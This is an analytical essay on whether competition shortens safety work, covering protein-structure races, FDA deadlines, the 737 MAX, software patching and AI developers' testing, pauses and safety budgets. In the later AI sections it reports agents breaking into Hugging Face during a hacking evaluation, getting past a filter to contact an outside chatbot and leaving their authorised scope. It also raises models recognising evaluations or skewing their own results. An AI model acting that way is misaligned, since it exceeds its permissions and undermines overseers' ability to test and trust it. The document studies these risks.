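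*Racing to Ruin* includes one example with prices and demand. Two firms sell the same product, the price depends on how much they produce, and better technology lowers their production costs. If the most that any customer would pay falls from 5 to 3 times the initial production cost, the level of technology beyond which the firms will not race rises from about 0.6 to 1.1 units. The race is longer in the less profitable market because the firms have less profit to lose in a disaster and each cost saving raises that profit by a larger percentage. The example does not vary how fiercely the firms compete on price.

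Economists have long disagreed about whether competition encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that firms need the prospect of temporary monopoly profits to innovate, and that large firms are better able to pay for research. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a competitive firm would, because the product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Both arguments depend on the difference between what a firm earns with the new product and what it would earn without it.

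Price competition can widen or narrow the gap between what a developer earns while it has the best model and what it earns once a rival catches up. Suppose a developer sells 10 million units a week and earns a margin of $7 on each while it is ahead. If its margin falls to $5 when a rival catches up, each extra week ahead is worth $20 million. If the rival's arrival sets off a price war and the margin falls to $1.50, the extra week is worth $55 million, so the developer has more reason to hurry. But if cheaper models have already pushed its margin down to $2.50 while it is ahead, and the margin would still fall to $1.50, the extra week is worth only $10 million.

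Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues combined the two arguments in 2005. Fiercer competition makes evenly matched firms innovate more to escape it, but it gives a firm that is far behind less reason to catch up, because the firm would only reach a market with thin margins. Innovation should therefore rise and then fall as competition increases. They found this inverted U in the patents of British firms from 1973 to 1994. Aamir Hashmi later found a weak negative relationship in American data, so the pattern may not be general.

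The leading AI developers are close together, which suggests that a price war could speed up the race between them while discouraging developers further behind. Prices in 2026 partly fit this. While only the cheaper models were falling in price, being in front became relatively more profitable, but the November cuts to the top price would reduce the reward for launching first. Aghion and his colleagues counted patents, though, and did not measure time spent on testing. A developer can also escape a price war by making its models cheaper to run, which gives it no reason to shorten a safety test.

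## Speed and quality in science, drug approval, aircraft and software

Structural biologists race to publish the shapes of proteins, and a public archive records how long they took and how good the result was. Researchers can therefore measure directly how racing affects the quality of the work, which they cannot do with patent counts or formal models of races.

### Racing to publish a protein

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the first structures determined for 20,434 proteins. To determine a structure, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals or the model usually gives a better structure. The Protein Data Bank, which archives the structures, checks each one with the same software, so scientists cannot overstate its quality. Hill and Stein combined three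 of the archive's measures into an index: how much detail the data show, how well the model fits data the scientist had set aside, and how many of the model's bond angles are implausible.

In their model, a scientist who spends time *m* on a project expects a reward of

*e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]*

*P* is the project's scientific potential, *Q(m)* is the quality reached after time *m*, and *r* is the discount rate. The scientist either finishes first, with probability *π*, and gets a share *a* of the credit, or finishes second and gets a smaller share *b*. Working longer raises *Q* but lowers *π*. *P* multiplies everything else, so it affects the scientist's pace only through competition. Promising projects attract more rivals, which makes waiting riskier, so the model predicts that the most important proteins get the most rushed work.

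The penalty for publishing second is moderate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), by the same researchers, found that teams beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal.

To test the model, Hill and Stein needed to know how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how highly cited the paper reporting the structure would be in its first three years, using facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, the gene that encodes it and the number of earlier papers about it. A statistical procedure picked the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but it is enough to separate promising proteins from unpromising ones on average.

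Roughly 10 percent of proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted potential were in a race, compared with 6 percent of those at the 10th. Competing laboratories also finished the high-potential proteins faster and did lower-quality work on them. The same scientists did worse work on their promising projects than on their other ones, so the lower quality is not only due to careless scientists choosing famous proteins.

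Important proteins may be harder to solve, but difficulty seems to explain little of the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only a tenth. Structural-genomics groups provide a stronger check. They receive public money to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and have little reason to care about being first. Only 19 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories.

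For unpromising proteins, structural-genomics groups and laboratories that compete for publication produced structures of similar quality. As the proteins' potential rose, quality fell in both, but much faster in the laboratories that compete for publication. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, since difficulty alone should have affected both about equally. They consider this estimate conservative because structural-genomics groups may compete a little too.

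| Comparison | Time on the project | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High- and low-potential proteins in competing laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the trend in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins and those of other organisms | 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
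| Survey of structural biologists, rival likely or unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | 3.4 percent lower score for planned checks |

The comparison with human proteins works because their medical uses attract more rivals, but they are no more complex than other proteins. However, a laboratory with a medical aim might also accept a rougher structure.

Hill and Stein surveyed 309 structural biologists, asking them to imagine a project and telling a random half that another team was probably working on it too. The answers suggest that competition would make the biologists work much faster but drop few checks, perhaps because they would work longer hours or put other projects aside. Only about one in ten invited biologists replied, and people may not do what they say they would. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned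 checks in most of them.

### What the repairs cost

About 35 percent of the competing laboratories' structures were too coarse for designing drugs, by a commonly cited threshold. Later teams replaced many of the poor ones. Counting only the best structure of each protein closes about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. However, the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best structure 4.1 years. Racing could therefore save a few months but leave drug designers waiting years for a usable structure.

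Improving a poor structure takes a lot of work because it usually requires new crystals. Suppose a careful team needs a year to produce a good structure, and a hasty team publishes a poor one after six months. The team that improves it has to start almost from scratch and work for a full year, so the field does 18 months of work for a structure that could have taken 12. By contrast, a scientist could add to an unfinished catalogue of bird species without repeating any work.

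Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure and depending on which repeats count as repairs. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5–8.8 billion. Some scientists would have redone old structures anyway as methods improved, so racing may not account for all of this cost. The estimate also leaves out the value of having a rough structure early, and Hill and Stein do not conclude that science should be less competitive.

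Structural biologists once had a custom that limited the damage from racing. When a team had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish the work without competing. Teams could still race to grow the crystals, which depends heavily on luck, but they had less reason to rush the later work, where care matters most. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained.

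### Drug approvals just before a deadline

A deadline can speed up work even without a rival. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has committed to deadlines for its reviews. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the targets as of 2008 were to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

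In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before an FDA review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates were very imprecise, and the true ratios could have been only slightly above one.

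FDA staff replied that the data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but stood by his conclusion and said that the agency's own records also had errors. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem later. That is about 13 drugs, so moving two or three to the other group could change the result noticeably.

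Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and linked the time pressure to safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed this analysis too.

Even with perfect data, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, while a doubtful one may take all the time available. Doubtful drugs would then cluster before the deadline and cause more problems later even if reviewers hadn't rushed. Drugs approved just after a deadline are a fairer comparison than those approved early, since they were probably at least as hard to judge as those approved just before it. The deadline studies are therefore much weaker evidence than the protein data that haste causes harm.

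### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with more efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing then decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, which would have taken much longer.

The new engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

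The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in its final report of September 2020 that competition with the A320neo had put Boeing under heavy pressure to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing still assumed afterwards that pilots would react within about four seconds. It had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down how much the aircraft differed from earlier 737s.

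These documents show that pressure from a rival's product can affect individual safety decisions, even at a company with decades of experience and a regulator that must approve every design. They cannot show how often this happens, because the committee investigated in response to two crashes and nobody examined equally hurried projects that turned out well. Airbus was in the same contest, and the A320neo had no comparable disaster. The discount for Southwest also had more to do with price and cost than with speed, so even in this case it is hard to say how much the race was to blame.

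After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing began work on a software fix while the aircraft kept flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second crash happened three months later. Regulators eventually cleared a corrected aircraft to fly, but the fix could not undo the harm from the crashes.

### Releasing software early and patching it

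Most software defects do much less harm than defects in drugs or aircraft, and vendors can correct every copy with a patch. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003; journal version 2006) uses a model to explain why vendors may sensibly release a product with known defects. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million, so a larger market makes early release more attractive.

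Suppose a vendor could remove a defect by delaying its product, at a cost of $2 per user. If it releases now, it must spend $5 million on a patch, and the defect costs each user $1 before the patch arrives. With 1 million users, the delay costs $2 million and early release costs $6 million, so waiting is better. With 10 million users, the delay costs $20 million and early release costs $15 million, so releasing early is better. If a carmaker had the same $2 delay cost per car but had to pay a mechanic $5 to fix each one, it would do better to wait however many cars it sold.

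The vendor's choice changes if users bear the harm. With 4 million users, releasing early costs $9 million in total, while delaying costs $8 million. But the vendor pays only $5 million of that $9 million, for the patch, so it releases early.

When Arora and his co-authors consider two competing firms, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier, with more bugs, and invests more in patches. A product with many bugs at launch can therefore be better for buyers, provided the vendor repairs it.

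Competition seems to encourage software vendors to repair security flaws. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that appeared in several vendors' products at once. Vendors patched sooner when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when it affected vendors in other markets. Disclosure may explain the second effect, which rivalry for customers cannot. Once any vendor publishes a patch, attackers can study it and attack products that still have the flaw.

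Arora and colleagues measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws, not how many flaws they shipped. Their result is compatible with competition leading to more defects at launch as well as faster patches.

Web browsers are an exception to the pattern. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, found that browser makers released security patches faster when the market was more concentrated. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so a maker with a larger share may have more revenue to protect by keeping its users safe. That explanation would fit the margin rule, though the study does not isolate this cause.

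A software patch protects only the users who install it. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) describes an audit of one city's computer systems that found between 1,500 and 2,000 vulnerabilities, some almost a year old. It also mentions proposals to make vendors pay users' costs of installing patches, which would give vendors more reason to remove defects before release.

### Which AI failures a developer can repair

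Early release does little damage if someone soon notices the defect, the maker can fix it cheaply, and the harm in the meantime is small. If the harm falls on the maker's own customers, they will also press for a fix. AI models differ from ordinary software on some of these points, and the differences depend largely on whether the developer runs the model itself.

| Failure | Who would probably notice first | What the developer can do | What it cannot undo |
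|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Users | Adjust the safeguards | Lost time and sales |
| False statements | Users who check the answers | Correct or retrain the model | Decisions people have already made |
| A way round the misuse safeguards | Testers or attackers | Block it or suspend the model | Help an attacker has already received |
| Theft of the model's parameters | Possibly nobody | Prevent the next theft | The stolen copy |
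| Dangerous abilities in an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | Publish a safer version | Copies already downloaded |

A developer that runs its own model can fix it faster than most software vendors can fix their products, because users have nothing to install. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards for everyone with one update, and could have switched the whole model off. When a model's flaws are needless refusals and everyday errors, releasing it early and improving it afterwards may well be the best policy, and the patching evidence suggests that rivals can speed up the improvement.

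Releasing early and fixing problems later is a bad policy for failures that nobody reports. An attacker who finds a way round the safeguards has good reason to keep quiet, while a customer whose request is blocked complains at once. So a developer that relies on complaints to find problems will tend to loosen its safeguards sooner than it strengthens them. If the misuse leads to deaths, a fix a day later doesn't help the victims. Tests for such failures are worth much more before release than after.

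Open weights are the clearest case of a release that a developer cannot recall. The developer can publish a corrected version, and companies that want a more reliable model will switch to it, much as they install software patches. Outsiders who examine the weights may also find some defects that the developer missed. But while a security patch protects the person who installs it, a stronger misuse safeguard limits what that person can do with the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon will therefore keep the old copy, or remove the safeguard from the new one by training the model further.

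The developer of an open-weight model can sell access through its own service before it publishes the weights, while it can still fix the model. If it or its testers find dangerous abilities during that time, it may decide not to publish. Waiting also gives a rival time to publish first.

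## What AI developers have done with testing time and safety budgets

AI developers rarely publish how long they tested a model or what the tests cost, so outsiders rely on company statements, journalists who spoke to staff, and inferences from dates. These sources give good evidence that developers time their releases with rivals in mind. The evidence that competition has led them to shorten safety tests is weaker, and nobody outside the companies can yet tell how the price cuts of 2026 affected safety budgets.

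### Reports of shortened tests

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week so that it could launch the model in May. One employee said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team confirmed the timing and said a week had been enough, but admitted that the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. The one-week test is well documented, but the role of competition is inferred from the timing, because OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference.

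The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes got less than a week, which one of them called "reckless". Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the Financial Times article, so they don't confirm it independently. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, gave some independent support that month by saying it had evaluated OpenAI's new o3 model in a relatively short time.

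The coverage linked the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. Testers know their deadlines but may know less about why managers set them.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, which is plausible. Ten testers who each try 20 dangerous requests a day need 60 days to make 12,000 attempts, and software could make that many in an afternoon. But automated tests mostly repeat known kinds of attack. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. So a developer could run more tests in a week than it once ran in six months and still miss faults that take people weeks to find.

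More testing time may also be less useful than it used to be. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors that models may be aware of its evaluations and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety. Running the same test for another month reveals little if the model is behaving well because it recognises the test.

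### Releases timed against rivals

The most direct evidence that a rival changed a developer's release dates comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman praised R1 on X, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He did not mention testing, and OpenAI could have saved time on something else. It is also unclear which releases moved. OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but Altman had already promised it for about then.

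Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model. The delay is evidence that Google reported its tests late, but not that it skipped them. Fradkin's data show that the model was already gaining users quickly in those weeks, when outsiders had no way to check Google's testing.

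In December 2025, about two weeks after Google launched Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports, he told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted more time to improve the model, but executives went ahead with the release. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the model had been in development for months and the code red was not the reason it came out that week.

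The memo is good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's priorities, but the projects Altman postponed were products rather than safety work. The employees reportedly wanted time to improve GPT-5.2, and those improvements may not have involved safety.

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. The timing suggests that they chose the day with each other in mind. Neither could have cut its tests short in response to a launch minutes earlier, but a developer that expects a rival to launch soon may do so in advance. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on testing Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to fix problems in the software that evaluated it. It also acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such work to influence its own results.

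Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company acknowledged in the public version that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. This shows that the company's lawyers considered the risk real enough to disclose, but not that Anthropic has skipped tests, because a prospectus lists whatever might go wrong.

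### Models that developers held back

Developers also slowed down in 2026, mostly after something went wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI then paused some of its training. The table lists this and other cases from August and September.

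| Developer | What it held back | Trigger | Rival launches around then | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face | Grok 4.6 from xAI, an experimental DeepSeek V4 Flash | Company statement |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Probably break-ins by its models at three organisations during tests | Grok 4.6 | Company statement, but the trigger is an inference |
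| OpenAI, September | GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, for all but a small group of testers | Its finding that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber risk | Claude Fable 5.1 | Company statement |
| Meta, by mid-September | A Muse model | Safety and security concerns | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 | Company statement |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and other work in which its most capable models used tools | An agent that got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected customers | Company statement, but press accounts differ on the trigger |
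| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Gemini 4 Argon, then Claude Fable 5.2 | Reporting |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the Muse delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI said an event on September 20 triggered the broader pause in late September, but the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

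Rivals kept launching models throughout, so developers will accept some delay without a common rule. This is evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which no developer can stop. But an incident or an alarming test result makes carrying on riskier. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI risked lawsuits, new regulation and another break-in if it changed nothing. A pause after such an event is therefore weak evidence of how a developer treats a test that has found no problem yet.

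The companies also kept selling while they paused. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol three days after it announced the August training pause. The September 22 launches came two days after the incident that OpenAI said triggered its broader pause. Nolan points out that they were also the first launches since Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower frontier development. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale about seven weeks after the news that GPT-6.1 Astra would not be sold. Customers could still buy the original Astra in the meantime, so OpenAI lost only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in.

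### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, Anthropic delayed a model with no incident to explain the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and called it proactive. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of some new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved.

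Anthropic used the time to protect its models' parameters from theft and to work on alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Those still being moved made up about 2 percent of its staff, which numbered about 5,300 at the end of September. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

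Amodei described six weeks as substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since smaller-scale research continued and the company may recover some of the time later. But it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

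Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only the company saw the original schedule and only it will decide when the safety work is finished. The post also notes that the products that bring in money now, including Fable 5.2 on November 9, were released as usual. But Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and even the post accepts that some training plan was rescheduled.

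The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, but a major index was adding the shares that day and funds that track it had to buy them, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that Anthropic often gave up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei's main example is Mythos, which he said the company held back from February to June, losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the company gave up a lot in several such choices, but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

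The same post reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's actions that point the other way, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power. It includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A developer that believes this has both safety and commercial reasons to hurry, and a common rule would have to address both.

### What developers spend on safety

OpenAI made the best-known safety budget pledge and apparently did not keep it. In July 2023, it promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar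 with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to giving it 20 percent.

OpenAI announced the pledge itself, anonymous sources reported the shortfall, and Leike gave a first-hand account but had just resigned over the issue. His complaint was about products, which sounds more like competition on features and release dates than on price. The pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so it was smaller than it sounds. If a developer's supply grows tenfold, 20 percent of the old supply is 2 percent of the new one.

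In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week went to safety work. The share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI agents, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic calls both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

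Ghaffary describes these figures as shares of the company's computing resources, but they leave out the chips that serve customers, so the share of the total must be lower. In Gan's baseline scenario, safety gets about 9 percent of research computing, 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported.

Computing power is also an incomplete measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Developers have no standard way to count either. The measure's main advantage is that outsiders may be able to check it. Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

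Anthropic has not said how much it spends on safety research. Wang and Soni found no figure in its draft prospectus, where Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain. The public filing does mention a $200 million commitment to study AI's economic effects with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

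Numbers in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic spends on computing power for safety. The company spent more than $7.3 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, including about $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. If the remaining $4.9 billion all went to research and 6 percent of that was for safety, Anthropic spent about $300 million on computing power for safety in six months, or a little under 2 percent of its revenue. The true figure could be well above or below this, because some of the $4.9 billion went to free users and other services, the 6 percent comes from a single week, and the estimate leaves out salaries.

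Anthropic does not need this quarter's sales to pay for safety work, because it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has also committed to paying around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, so a price war could make managers more careful about spending on every kind of research long before the company ran out of money.

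Other developers have published less information that outsiders can compare. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers on their safety practices. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, Meta and DeepSeek got a D. The graders relied largely on what companies disclose, so the grades reflect policies and openness more than budgets.

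### Safety budgets and the price cuts of 2026

Anthropic's sample week ran from July 13 to 20, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). OpenAI made its first large price cut ten days later, and most of the year's other cuts followed. The figure therefore dates from near the start of the price war, and measuring the price war's effect would require at least one more figure from after it. The half-year accounts in the prospectus, which end on June 30, and the December 2025 index are both older.

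Safety staffing is the only measure with a reported change after most of the price cuts, and it increased. Anthropic moved people into safety work in the autumn, after it had lowered the prices of several models. This does not fit the idea that lower prices immediately shrink safety teams. But any one of three other developments in the same months could have outweighed an effect of prices: the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face, new political attention and Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic also says that it preserved its margins. If it did, the price cuts may not have put much pressure on its budget.

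Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly. In later figures, safety's share of research computing could fall while the amount rises. If the company doubled its research computing and safety's share dropped from 6 to 4 percent, safety researchers would have a third more computing power than before. Capability research would have grown faster, however, and the share may matter more than the amount to a developer worried about whether safety is keeping pace with capabilities.

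Knowing what the extra computing power achieved would also help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues warned that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automated research speeds up capabilities more than safety, and they proposed measures to track this.

### Why the record does not prove that competition caused cuts

Journalists do not pick launches at random. Suppose developers release 40 models, 20 of them close to a rival's launch, and rush the tests of five models in each group of 20. Reporters who investigate only the launches close to a rival's will find five rushed tests, all in competitive weeks, even though competition made no difference. Staff who are worried about a launch are also more likely to call a reporter than satisfied staff.

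The evidence of restraint has the opposite bias, because most of it comes from companies with a reason to publicise it. Developers do not announce that they have dropped a test, and they may not announce that they have added two weeks of testing either, so counting the reported cases would not show which is more common.

Even a well-documented cut in testing time can have several causes. OpenAI's tests became more automated as they became shorter, so their length does not measure how thorough they were. Managers may also have lost interest in a test that had never found anything, or have wanted a product ready for a conference regardless of what Google did. Showing that competition was responsible would require knowing how long OpenAI would have tested the same model if no rival had been about to launch, and no public record contains that information.

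The release of DeepSeek R1 comes closest to a natural experiment on whether competition shortens testing, because its success seems to have surprised American developers. If OpenAI had published its test plans from before and after the release, outsiders could see whether it cut testing time. The public evidence consists of Altman's promise to bring some releases forward and, three months later, the Financial Times report of shorter tests. This timing is consistent with competition from DeepSeek shortening the tests, but OpenAI had already tested GPT-4o in a week in 2024, before R1's release.

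A better study would compare planned and actual testing time across many launches. Suppose a developer plans four weeks of tests for each of ten models, and rivals launch unexpectedly during five of those periods. If the developer stops testing after two weeks in those five cases but completes the other five, competition is the likely cause. The study could also count the serious faults that appeared after release in each group, which would show whether cutting the tests short mattered.

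Competition also gives developers a reason to keep such records secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

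Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations similar access to its internal data and to let them monitor figures such as the split of its computing power. Rivals would learn much less from a schedule of planned and actual test dates than from research methods, so the company could publish the schedule with fewer redactions.

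## Release policies, common rules and competition law

A release policy is a developer's set of rules for when, to whom and after what tests it makes a model available. If a developer fixes its tests in advance, it would have to break its own rules to skip one in the week a competitor launches. Rivals that believe the policy can also take it into account in their own plans.

In the earlier example, a developer keeps testing only if it thinks its rival is less than 60 percent likely to launch. If it puts the chance at 70 percent, another week of tests costs it $22.5 million on average and is worth $20 million, so it releases the model. If it lowers its estimate to 40 percent because of the rival's policy, the average cost of the week falls to $15 million and it keeps testing.

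A developer writes its own release policy and can change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made some of their commitments depend on what rivals do.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests new models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, and decides what safeguards they need. When it announced this second version of the framework in April 2025, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

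The clause drew criticism at once, as Fortune (2025) reported. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, praises its clearer structure but points to a separate weakness, that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. A developer in a hurry could therefore accept weaker evidence without changing the policy.

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. It said the new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards as models improve, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One measure is closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which increases the computing power they need by about 20 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On the same chips, a 100-day run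 could therefore take about 120 days, so a safety requirement can slow a developer down even if it doesn't directly limit the pace of development.

### How a lower standard can spread

Suppose three careful developers each have safeguards that an attacker can get past 5 percent of the time. An attacker who tries all three models has a 14 percent chance of getting dangerous help from at least one, if the attempts are independent. If a fourth developer releases a model whose safeguards fail half the time, the attacker's chance rises to 57 percent.

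The first careful developer now considers a cheaper safeguard that fails 15 percent of the time. This safeguard is still far more protective than the careless rival's, and using it raises the attacker's overall chance of success by only 4.5 percentage points. If the developer decides that this increase is not meaningful, it can make the change. The same change by the second developer adds 4.0 points, and by the third 3.6, so each change is easier to justify than the one before. Once all three have switched, the attacker's chance of success is 69 percent.

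The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate why a developer might want such a clause. Without the careless rival, the first developer's change would have raised the attacker's chance by 9 points instead of 4.5. The rival's release halves the benefit of the stronger safeguard, which still costs as much and annoys customers as much. A developer that kept it might lose business to the rival and protect few people.

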